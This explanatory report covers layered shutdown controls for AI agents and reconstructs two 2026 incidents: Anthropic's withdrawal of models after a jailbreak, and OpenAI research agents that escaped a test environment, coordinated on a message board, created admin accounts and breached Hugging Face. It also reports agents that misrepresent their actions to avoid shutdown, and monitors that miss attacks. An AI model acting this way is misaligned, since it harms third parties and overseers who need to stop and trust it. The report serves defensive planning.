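# Layered kill switches for AI: internal shutdown, blocking of incoming AI traffic, and halting clusters within minutes

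## What is an AI kill switch, and what does it have to stop?

An AI kill switch is any prepared means of stopping an AI system quickly, from suspending one user's account to cutting the power to a data centre. The idea comes from industrial machinery. Factory presses have emergency-stop buttons, trains have dead-man's controls that brake when the driver lets go, and nuclear reactors have rods that drop into the core and end the reaction. These devices work without the machine's cooperation because, as Lee, Kim and Park (2025) observe in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, the ability to halt belongs to the machine's surroundings rather than to the machine itself.

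With AI, people use the term more loosely. USA Today applies it to any guardrail that could prevent or disrupt unwanted actions by AI agents, which would include ordinary content filters. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses "Off Switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that the world would need to halt dangerous AI development on demand. The most useful definition for emergencies comes from *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It defines a kill switch as something that lets an organisation rapidly shut down processes that it believes are contributing to a harmful event already under way. Belief is the right standard because whoever uses the switch will usually have to act before the facts are known.

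At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed commitments that the press reported as a kill switch. *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'* (Sloan, 2024) quotes their pledge "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep its risks below certain thresholds. The companies defined no thresholds and took on no legal duty, and the pledge provides no means of stopping a system that is already running. Later that year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required actual kill switches. The subject came back in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. The AI Kill Switch Act followed two days later, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch'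 is complicated*, and the security company JetStream was selling an "AI Kill Switch" before the end of the month. By the end of September, ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* had listed two further bills, and Newsom had ordered a panel to study kill switches, The Indian Express (2026) reported.

### One request, from the user to the cluster

Suppose an office worker asks an AI agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The worker types the request into a company application. This application is a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model itself is a large file of numbers, called model weights, which a developer produced by training. It takes in text and returns text, and can do nothing else on its own. The harness and model together make an agent, which can use tools to take actions over many steps. Government agencies define the term in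 much the same way in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which describes an agent as relying on an AI model to interpret and reason.

The harness is the nearest place to stop the job. The company can end the harness's process or revoke the credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) it uses. Otherwise, the harness adds its own instructions to the worker's request and sends both towards the model. Some companies route this traffic through a gateway, a server that every call from an agent must pass through and that can inspect or block those calls. Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity firm ProCircular told IT Brew that he likes gateways because staff can check the calls there for sudden spikes or unusually large withdrawals of data.

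The request next reaches the model's developer, whose servers check which customer's key came with it. The developer can refuse the key or suspend the whole account. A request that passes goes to one of many copies of the model on a cluster, a large set of accelerator chips and their host machines, networked to work as one system. Running a trained model to produce an answer is called inference. The systems that start, stop and configure inference form the control plane, which the developer's engineers can use to withdraw the model from every machine at once. If the control plane fails, they can still disconnect the network cables or cut the power.

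The harness receives a line of text asking for a payment, with an amount and an account number, and carries it out by opening a connection to the bank. The company can prevent this with outbound blocking, which keeps an AI system from opening connections out of the environment it runs in. The bank can prevent it with inbound blocking, which refuses connections from AI systems at the edge of the network it protects. Once the bank has accepted the instruction, stopping the agent may not cancel it. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* describes a similar case, in which the business would have to find out whether the payment was pending, completed or still possible to stop. A longer task repeats this loop dozens or hundreds of times, and a kill switch stops the next turn without undoing the earlier ones.

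Where to cut off an AI system depends on which part has gone wrong. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compared the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and script. He told USA Today that a harness that loses its connection to OpenAI can switch to Anthropic, then to a private cloud model, then to a Chinese one. Because a harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can sit anywhere on the internet, he concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That seems too strong for the ordinary case, where a company knows where its harness runs and can end it, but it is closer to the truth for a harness on machines that nobody has found. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre offered a more practical lesson in August 2026, according to Gulf News. It said that ending an agent's own processes may not be enough, so emergency controls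 may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models.

### Five things one might want to stop

"Shut it down" can refer to any of five targets, and each stop leaves a good deal running.

| Target | What the stop acts on | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Its harness, credentials and permissions | The model, and every other agent that uses it |
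| One customer's access | The customer's account and keys at the developer | The model for everyone else, and the customer's harness, which may turn to another provider |
| One model, everywhere its developer runs it | Every machine that performs inference with those weights | The developer's other models, and any copies outside its control |
| A training run | The job that is still changing the weights | Models already trained, including saved earlier versions of the one in training |
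| A whole cluster | Its chips, network or power | Other clusters, which may hold the same model |

Most commercial products target the entries at the top of the table. JetStream's switch revokes a single agent's permissions while the others keep running, according to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026). MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports MuleSoft's assurance that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but cites no test of that claim.

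An operator can cut off one group of users only if its records distinguish them from everyone else. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to its newest models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not separate US users from the rest, so it had to disable the models for everyone, as a law firm recounts in Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*.

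Training runs need their own switch. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) treat the powers to restrict training, inference and post-training (the further adjustment of a model after its main training) as separate capacities. They do so because halting training does little about a dangerous system that has already been trained, so attention has to move to inference. Models that are not on sale can also do damage. The OpenAI models in the July incident were research models under test, so suspending every customer account would not have stopped them.

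Stopping everything in one building "could be trivially easy", according to Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, by pulling a plug or blocking internet access. But pulling the plug also stops all the other work in the data centre. Vermeer told USA Today that a company might rationally never do it if a shutdown would anger customers and the company faced no liability for holding back. This is a reason to have narrow stops as well as the broad one. Feldgoise and colleagues match the type of stop to the incident. Refusing certain network addresses or restricting access to the model may be enough for a malicious customer of a commercial model. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, and more people to coordinate them.

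### Slowing, suspending, shutting down, deleting

Stops also differ in degree. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a regulator to consider a graduated list of measures: slowing a system's inference or limiting its users' access or its computing power; disabling one capability; suspending the system; shutting it down; and moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

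Throttling slows the system without stopping it, which gives the operator useful time to respond to an attack that needs thousands of attempts but can't prevent a single wrongful payment. Suspension stops the work but keeps accounts, settings and, where possible, the state of the task, so that the operator can resume it. Shutdown ends the processes, and anything they had not saved is lost. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a "hard stop" of this kind, which closes network connections, terminates the containers in which the software runs and revokes the agent's keys. Deletion goes further and erases the model's weights.

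Emergency plans normally don't include deleting the model. The US House of Representatives bill would require a company under an emergency order to preserve the model weights and the telemetry (the system's logs and measurements). Investigators need the logs to see what the system did, and the weights to test whether the same model does it again when given the same inputs in a sealed environment. Preservation also allows the system to be restored after a false alarm. The bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, and few people would press a button early if doing so destroyed that much. Deletion adds little in the first minutes, because stored weights do nothing until someone loads them onto chips, and erasing one copy doesn't affect the others.

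Someone can steal or restart a preserved model, so the operator has to store the weights where the ordinary control plane cannot load them without fresh approval. Cutting the power erases anything held only in working memory, which is a reason to suspend the model and copy that memory first if the harm allows time for it.

### The three layers

One way to arrange all this is in three layers, each there for a different failure.

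Internal controls let an operator stop the systems it runs itself by ending a harness, refusing a key, withdrawing a model or halting a cluster. They are the most precise tools available, but they work only if the operator notices the trouble, decides to act and still holds the controls. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), lists four ways this can fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act, because the system is operating autonomously. The system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or people may not agree quickly enough that the threshold for shutdown has been crossed. The paper adds that a capable system could cause all four failures at once by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, so multiplying four small probabilities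 together would understate the risk.

Inbound blocking lets other organizations protect themselves when an AI's internal controls fail. A hospital or a bank can refuse a connection without knowing where the AI runs or waiting for its operator to act. The AI keeps running, though, and networks without the barrier stay exposed. Lee and colleagues examine a way outsiders might stop the agent itself, by planting text in a web page that induces it to halt. They call this an external kill switch. It works only if the agent heeds what it reads, whereas a refused connection, like a factory stop button, doesn't depend on cooperation from what it is meant to stop.

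Communication lines determine how soon a shutdown order takes effect, though they don't stop anything themselves. Any delay uses up part of the latency budget, which is the time allowed for a shutdown, divided among its steps from detection to confirmation. People can easily use up most of that time. Axios reports that under OpenAI's new procedure, responders to an alarm must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. If finding the right person at another company then takes an hour, halting the cluster in two minutes rather than five makes little difference. The order should travel by an out-of-band channel, which doesn't depend on the network or systems being shut down.

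The line that carries the stop command can also break. A lease is a permission to run that expires unless someone renews it, so the system stops if renewals no longer arrive. Such a control fails closed, meaning that it stops the system or refuses access when it breaks or loses contact. The drawback is that a cut cable can halt a healthy cluster. The line also has to carry status reports back, because a large shutdown is likely to leave stragglers, which are machines or processes that keep running after the rest have stopped.

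No published proposal appears to combine all three layers. Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke Security, comes close to the first two in advising IT Brew's readers to control their own agents and keep outside agents out of their systems. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a post by the campaign group ControlAI, covers the first and third. It proposes switches for companies and governments, with the Moscow–Washington hotline as a model, and regular drills, but no barriers around the networks at risk. An appendix on emergency shutdown by Barnett and colleagues covers tracing a rogue system's hardware, shutting down data centres, identity checks to limit the system's spread, and circuit breakers for markets and power grids, but it doesn't include a channel for sending the shutdown order. The explainer by Feldgoise and colleagues comes closest to a combined design. It covers chips, data centres,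 networks and software, assigns each level an owner who can carry out a stop, and lists how to contact that owner among the questions that anyone issuing an order may have to answer. However, it presents these measures as options for officials to choose from according to the incident. The three-layer design combines parts of these separate proposals with practices already in use, so each layer needs its own evidence.

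## How does a developer shut down its own AI system?

A developer that runs an agent on its own model, as OpenAI did in the July incident, controls nearly every point where the agent can be stopped, from the harness to the stored weights. The difficulty is deciding quickly which one to use.

The eight controls below are listed roughly from narrowest to broadest. The inference gateway is the server that passes requests to a model, and the scheduler is the program that assigns work to a cluster's machines.

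| Control | What stops | What continues | What can restart the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a session | One conversation or task | The user's other sessions, and any program the agent has already launched | The user, or a harness that retries after an error |
| Suspend an account | New requests under that customer's keys | Other customers, and the customer's own harness | A second account, or another provider's model |
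| Revoke an agent's credentials | Its access to services that check them | The agent's process, and its use of anything that needs no credentials | A spare credential, or another agent that holds its own |
| Disable a tool | Every agent's use of that tool, such as payments | The agents' other tools | A different tool that can do the same job |
| Close the inference gateway for one model | Every agent and customer that reaches the model through it | Jobs that reach the model by another route | Rules that redirect failed requests to another gateway or model |
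| Cancel jobs at the scheduler | Running and queued work, including training runs | Processes that someone started outside the scheduler | Timed triggers, and software that replaces failed jobs |
| Cut outbound network access | Traffic from the environment to the outside | Computation inside it, and orders that outside systems have accepted | A second route out, or an automatic update that restores the old rules |
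| Lock the weights | Any new loading of the model | Copies already in the chips' memory, and copies elsewhere | Anyone who can approve a new load |

Some broad controls don't stop a system immediately. Locking the weights keeps software or staff from loading the model again after other controls have stopped it, but a model already in the chips' memory keeps answering. Similarly, a network rule that refuses only new connections leaves existing ones open, so the operator has to close those too.

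Controls at a gateway take effect at the agent's next request. MintMCP's *Operational controls*, the manual for a gateway between agents and their tools, describes a switch that rejects every tool call from an organisation, including calls from existing sessions, with no grace period. Work already under way between requests still runs to its end, usually within seconds, but an agent can also launch an ordinary program that runs for hours without needing the model again.

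In an incident, operators tend to use several controls at once. On 28 July 2026, security monitoring at AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. Staff found that an agent under evaluation had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project. The agent had done this in only one run, but staff stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access as well, which was sensible while nobody could be sure about the other runs.

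### What survives when the process ends

The most obvious way to stop a program is to end its process. For an agent, that leaves at least five things alive.

The most mundane obstacles to a shutdown are automatic restarts and queued work. Cluster software typically records how many copies of a program should be running and starts a replacement when one disappears. Unless the operator also changes that record, the software treats a deliberate stop like a crash, and the replacement picks up the tasks still waiting in the queue. Triggers, which start an agent at a set time or when an email arrives, can also start it again. In the workplace software Notion, disabling an agent stops its triggers from firing and pauses the agent if it is running, according to Notion's *Update agent status*. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) uses "kill switch" for a much narrower feature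 that detects triggers firing repeatedly on the same records and can disable them, mainly to save the customer money.

An agent can start child agents to handle parts of its task, and these may run as separate jobs on other machines. Shutting down the parent agent does not stop a child that has its own process and permissions. Child agents are also harder to find. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that operators cannot always see them or the chains of delegation behind them.

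Credentials often keep working after a developer decides to revoke them. Many services accept a token, a signed piece of data, after checking its signature and expiry time but without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle* describes a product in which even permanently revoking an agent leaves its existing tokens valid until they expire. If a token has an hour left, the agent, or anyone who has stolen the token, can keep using it for up to an hour. Preventing new tokens from being issued can also take several steps. Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, tells administrators to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues its authorisations. If the agent holds tokens from several unconnected online services, staff must revoke them at each one, a problem that NHIMG, a publisher on machine identities, calls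 fragmented revocation.

The fifth thing that remains after a shutdown is any instruction that another system has already accepted, such as the invoice payment described earlier, an email or a change to someone else's database. Someone has to cancel or repair each one in the system that received it.

In *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*, a blog post of 20 August 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised operators to be ready to restrict an agent's network access and cut its link to the model. The post says operators should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" on an agent immediately, according to Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the post is interim and that formal guidance will replace it.

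Cutting the link to the model works because a harness has to call the model for every new decision. Once the responses stop, the agent stalls, and so do its child agents and any restarted copy that uses the same model. The operator does not have to find them first. The cut does not stop programs the agents have already launched, and a harness with another provider's key can switch models. The network restriction covers both, at least for anything they try outside their environment.

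How easily an operator can cut off an agent depends on how the operator set up the network beforehand. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) sets out the four levels of network access that the NCSC describes. At the first level, the agent can reach the whole internet. At the second, it can reach only an approved list of destinations, and at the third, only the service that runs its model. The fourth allows no outside access, and the model runs inside the agent's sandbox, the contained environment that limits what it can touch. At level three, the operator has one connection to cut. Level four is safer in ordinary use, but it leaves no outside connection to cut. The NCSC also advises separating the agent's execution from inference where possible, and at level four an operator could do this by putting the model on a different machine within the sealed environment.

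### One payment and two further agents

Suppose a developer uses its own model to run a purchasing agent. At 14:02 the agent instructs the company's bank to pay a supplier £40,000. It then starts two more agents, one to match invoices with orders and one to email suppliers about late deliveries. At 14:05 a monitor flags that the account number on the payment doesn't match the supplier's record.

If the engineer on duty ends only the purchasing agent's process, the problem may get worse, because the scheduler registers a failed job and restarts it. The new copy reads its task list, finds no confirmation of the payment because the first copy ended before recording one, and pays another £40,000. Meanwhile, the other two agents keep running, perhaps using the same bad record.

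A safer order is this:

1. Refuse further actions. The engineer disables the payment tool and blocks all three agents at the inference gateway. If the records don't show which agents the first one started, the engineer blocks every agent in the purchasing system.
2. Call the bank. A second person does this at the same time as the first step, because the chance to cancel a payment may last only minutes. That person uses their own login, not the agent's.
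3. Turn off whatever would restart the work: pause the queue, disable the triggers and set the required number of copies to zero.
4. Revoke the credentials of all three agents, close their open sessions, and write down the expiry time of any token that nobody can cancel.
5. Cut the agents' environment off from outside networks, including connections that are already open.
6. Copy the logs and working memory. Then end the processes, starting with the parent so that it cannot replace its children.
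7. Check for survivors. The engineer compares the list of known agents with what is actually running, and watches the gateway for refused calls. A new call from any of the three identities means that a copy is still alive somewhere, or that someone else has its credentials.
8. Before restarting anything, establish by hand what happened to the payment, correct the task list and issue new credentials.

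The quick, reversible refusals come first, and the step that destroys evidence comes late. An engineer should change the order when the harm is spreading. If the agents were attacking another company's network, the engineer would cut outbound access first, even though some of the evidence would be lost. Some tasks, such as moving records between two databases, are dangerous to interrupt halfway. MuleSoft advises its customers to decide in advance what a soft stop and a hard stop mean for each critical agent. A hard stop cuts traffic at once, while a soft stop might let the agent finish its current step.

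### Keeping the switch out of the agent's reach

Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. In joint guidance published in May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain warned that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown. A developer therefore needs a shutdown mechanism that works whether or not the model cooperates, and must confirm the shutdown with evidence from outside the model.

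A developer therefore cannot rely on a written instruction to stop. Such an instruction can fail even when the model doesn't resist it. On long tasks, a harness may compress earlier text to save space, and Turner reports that the NCSC is concerned this could remove important constraints. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions but says operators must also use technical controls.

The switch should run on separate machines, under separate accounts, with staff logins that nothing in the agent's environment can use. This separation is hard for an AI developer to maintain because its agents may write and deploy the code that runs the developer's infrastructure. An agent that can change the gateway's code can change the switch, even if it has no permission to trigger it. A human therefore needs to review every change to the shutdown system.

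The workload should also have no rights over the systems around the switch, such as permissions and logs. The Five Eyes guidance would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and would let them delegate tasks without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what. The engineer in the example needs that record in the first minute to see which agents the purchasing agent started. The guidance would also bar agents from writing to the logs, require a person to review any request to delete logs, and use several independent monitors to compare agents' own reports with system records.

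Failing closed depends on when the system checks permission. The guidance describes a customer-support agent that obtains broad access at start-up and keeps relying on that old approval after an attacker has compromised one of its components. Revoking the permission centrally would achieve nothing until the agent asked again. The remedy is to check every request against a central decision point and to refuse the request if that point doesn't answer. (A lease applies the same idea to permission to run at all.)

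If requests are blocked whenever the central decision point is down, a fault there can halt every healthy agent, so engineers will be tempted to let requests through during an outage. An attacker, or an agent trying to keep working, could then get around the control by causing an outage. Running several copies of the decision point is a better solution. The guidance also recommends failover, in which a backup takes over from a failed component, but a failover system that treats a stopped agent as a failed one will bring it back. Engineers therefore have to design stop orders to override the systems that keep services available.

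None of this helps with an agent that nobody knows about. The Five Eyes agencies recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, regularly comparing it with what is running, and denying access to any agent or key it does not list. Denying access matters most in an emergency, because an unknown agent already has no access, so staff do not have to find it first. Many organisations are far from doing this. MuleSoft cites a survey of 306 chief information security officers in which fewer than half could identify every agent running in their organisation. MuleSoft sells a registry, so it has an interest in the figure, but the other evidence does not make it implausible.

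Besides listing agents, a developer's inventory needs to record which models are on which machines, including test copies and saved versions. Without this record, engineers won't know which hosts to disconnect.

Rehearsals show whether the list and the switch work. The Five Eyes guidance calls for tested procedures to detect, contain and recover from a compromised agent, and MuleSoft suggests stopping and restoring an agent that isn't in live use, so that staff have practised before an emergency. A useful drill would include a child agent and an unexpired token, since a test on a single idle agent will almost always pass. In May 2026 the NCSC told organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The NCSC's August advice adds that operators may want to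 run autonomous agents only in office hours at first, when more people are watching, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved reliable.

### What the commercial switches cover

Companies can buy part of this instead of building it all. The products mostly work on the customer's side, acting on agents' identities and connections, and don't reach the developer's scheduler or model weights.

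MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch works at the model proxy, a gateway between a company's agents and the models they use. Each agent presents a signed token with its identity, and the proxy refuses any identity that an operator has quarantined. According to MuleSoft's manual, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the block applies only at proxies where the customer has individually installed the kill-switch policy, and only on gateways that the customer manages itself. MuleSoft's promotional material, however, describes the switch as blocking traffic across every proxy simultaneously. The customer must also register each agent to be monitored. An agent that calls a model directly with its own key would bypass the switch.

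The companion detection feature flags leaks of personal data, attempts to gain extra privileges, and prompt injection, in which hidden text in a document or web page hijacks an agent. A person must review a flag before the feature quarantines anything. By default, it waits an hour before repeating the same alert about the same agent, which can delay the response if an operator misses the first one.

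CrowdStrike, a much larger security company, came to the idea late. On 3 September 2026 its chief product officer, AJ Shipley, said that it had no kill switch yet, at least in the form customers might expect (SiliconANGLE, *CrowdStrike’s Falcon Guardian shrinks an AI agent’s blast radius*, 2026). Two months later, the company announced one. An administrator can use it to stop an agent, keep it from relaunching on a chosen machine or group of machines, and cut its access to the company network. CrowdStrike advertises the power to terminate an agent where it runs, but according to the same announcement, the stop works at the gateway for now and will come to the endpoint (the laptop or server itself) only "soon". Blocking the relaunch addresses one weakness of ending a process, which is that the agent can start again. The company's inventory of known and unapproved agents covers Windows and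 macOS, according to CrowdStrike (2026), but AI clusters generally run Linux.

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of Mitiga, thinks the products solve the easier half of the problem. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, he says the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop and proving afterwards what it did. Mitiga is itself a security company, but the evidence from developers supports him. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials each, in connection with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. The monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight attacks every time. A kill switch that waits for an alert would not have activated in most of those cases.

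One partial reply, from MuleSoft, is that if a stop can be undone in seconds, it is reasonable to act on suspicion, since a false alarm does little harm. That holds for an agent that drafts reports, but less well for one that handles orders or payments, because restoring the agent to its earlier state does not restore the systems around it. The other partial reply is to stop more than one agent. A developer that knows something is wrong, but not where, can close the gateway for the whole model and look for the source afterwards. This is disruptive, but it does not require finding the source first.

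Vendors and developers also disagree about whether a person should have to trigger the shutdown. MuleSoft and CrowdStrike both present the human decision as a selling point, and Okta's switch never activates by itself. Trust3 AI, a smaller vendor, offers a switch that can trigger automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*. OpenAI's monitor reads the reasoning that agents write down as they work and alerts staff, but Axios reports that the company's goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. Automation saves the minutes a person would spend deciding, but it also means that no one checks the detector's errors before the switch acts on them. It is easiest to justify for narrow, reversible controls, where a mistaken stop interrupts one agent for a few minutes,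 and hardest for controls that would take a model away from every customer.

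## How quickly have developers stopped their models so far?

Outsiders have enough timestamps to reconstruct two shutdowns from the summer of 2026. On 12 June Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers, just over four and a half hours after the US government ordered it to restrict them. In July OpenAI took more than eight days to raise an alarm about agents that had broken into another company, and another five and a half hours to begin stopping them. It then took ten more days to find the last version of the model that it has reported.

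The two jobs were very different. Anthropic was withdrawing a product. It knew which two models to stop, customers had to request them by name, and no attack was under way. OpenAI was halting research workloads, and had to find out which ones were responsible before it could stop them all. The total times therefore don't show which company is better at stopping a model. The times for each stage are more useful because they show where the time went.

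### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations. Two days later Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that gets round its safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), citing a source at Anthropic, reports that the government phoned at 1 pm Eastern time on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them running, arguing that the jailbreak was fairly simple and that people could get the same results from other models. The written directive arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

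Anthropic has not published when access ended. The best evidence comes from a software developer, Simon Willison (2026), whose script sent Fable a one-word message about once a minute. The model answered at 9:57 pm and was unavailable at 9:59, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive and almost nine hours after the telephone call. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) also puts the end at about 10 pm. But Willison's log covers only one account and one way of accessing the model, so other customers may have lost access earlier or later.

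Anthropic announced the suspension before it had fully taken effect. The notice appeared on its status page at 8:50 pm, according to a copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Willison was still using Fable in Anthropic's chat application and its coding tool at 9:01, and his script kept getting answers for almost another hour. Anthropic may have withdrawn access in stages, or it may have posted the notice when it gave the order, before the order took effect. Repeated test requests from outside are better evidence that a model has stopped than the operator's announcement.

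It is hard to tell how much of the 4 hours and 38 minutes was technical work. About three and a half hours passed before the status notice, and Axios reports that Anthropic's executives were also talking to the administration after they learned of the export rules. The company disputed the order and was not responding to an attack. The figure is best read as an upper limit on how long it took to switch off one customer's access, and as weak evidence of how quickly Anthropic could act in an emergency.

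Anthropic also sells its models through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. At 9:26 pm AWS told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions, according to a copy of the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The stop on AWS therefore depended on a second company carrying out Anthropic's request. The notice gives no completion time, and neither Google nor Microsoft appears to have published a completion time for its own platform.

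The suspension also affected companies that had built the models into their own products. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable across Copilot, its coding assistant, the same day. GitLab, which sells a similar assistant, still listed Fable as an option on 13 June, and users who chose it got errors until engineers fixed the service, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026). The errors were only a nuisance, because no model was processing the requests. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a law firm's note to clients, raised a more worrying possibility, advising companies to check whether a supplier could keep routing requests to a suspended model unless the companies took steps to prevent it.

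The stop was broader than the order, which covered only foreign nationals. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this was because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Herrera and Nolan report that a few weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off Mythos for a single telecommunications company. Anthropic knew exactly which customer to cut off, and a source close to Anthropic said that it did so quickly.

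Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms and promised to restore it on partner clouds as quickly as possible. Classmethod, a Japanese reseller, tested Fable 5 that day and got answers through one AWS route and errors from two others (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026).

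Customers had waited nearly three weeks, about a hundred times as long as the withdrawal took. Little of that delay can have come from the switch itself, because Anthropic had to negotiate with the government and train a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic was not free in June to decide on the restart itself, and an operator without that freedom cannot quickly undo a mistaken stop.

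### The July incident, from first alert to last checkpoint

The agents in the OpenAI case were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with the usual safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. The test environment had controls meant to isolate the models from the internet, but the agents got past these controls. The dates and times below are in UTC and come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026.

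On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found its agents exchanging messages on a board they had improvised. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. One likely reason is that a hacking test produces behaviour that looks like hacking, so such an alert can seem to show only that the test is working.

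The agents carried on, and late on 4 July their activity brought down an internal software service. Responders opened an incident at 19:50 on 5 July and found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version online by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. But they treated the problem as a compromised server and left the models alone. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July agents were on the internet again.

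The agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, and the intrusion continued until 13 July. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' transcripts and counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which 700 joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

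OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 on 19 July. It concerned internal systems, and staff did not yet see a link with Hugging Face. They began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. (The report's introduction dates the initial containment to 20 July, but its detailed timeline puts these first stops on the evening of 19 July.) By 20 July they had blocked all new launches of the test. They also blocked outbound network access from the whole research environment and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. The same day, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials.

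The rest of the shutdown took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the family of internal research models behind most of the attack, and they locked the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July, staff found and shut down one more checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training) from the same family that was still handling a little traffic.

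| Interval | Length | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| Alert on 27 June to the first data taken from Hugging Face | About 14 days | Staff had decided against stopping the run |
| Resumption on 7 July to renewed internet access | A day at most | Nobody had yet noticed a new problem |
| First data taken, 11 July 04:38, to the alert, 19 July 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours | Noticing |
| Alert to the first stops, 19 July 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes | Investigating and deciding |
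| First stops to the report that the family was shut down, 23 July | About 4 days | Finding and stopping workloads |
| First stops to the halt in training and inference, 25 July | About 6 days | Extending the stop to related models |
| First stops to the last known checkpoint, 29 July | About 10 days | Finding every version |

### Noticing, deciding and finding

Most of the damage happened during the eight days when the agents' activity went unnoticed. OpenAI's shutdown did nothing to limit the breach of Hugging Face, because the agents' recorded activity there had ended six days before anyone stopped a run. The stops on 19 July interrupted a later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

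The eight days also understate the delay. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had already seen an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, in late May. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand that the agents were communicating or what that meant. This part of the delay came from the team's observations not reaching the people who could act on them, which better detectors would not have fixed.

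Using a kill switch on 27 June would probably not have been enough if staff had stopped only that run. When OpenAI paused its cyber evaluations over the outage a week later, it closed the known holes before resuming on 7 July, and the agents found new ones within a day. Stopping on 27 June would have helped if it had led staff to ask why agents in separate tests were communicating, and to keep the tests closed until they knew. The decision to resume on 7 July therefore matters at least as much as the decision not to stop on 27 June.

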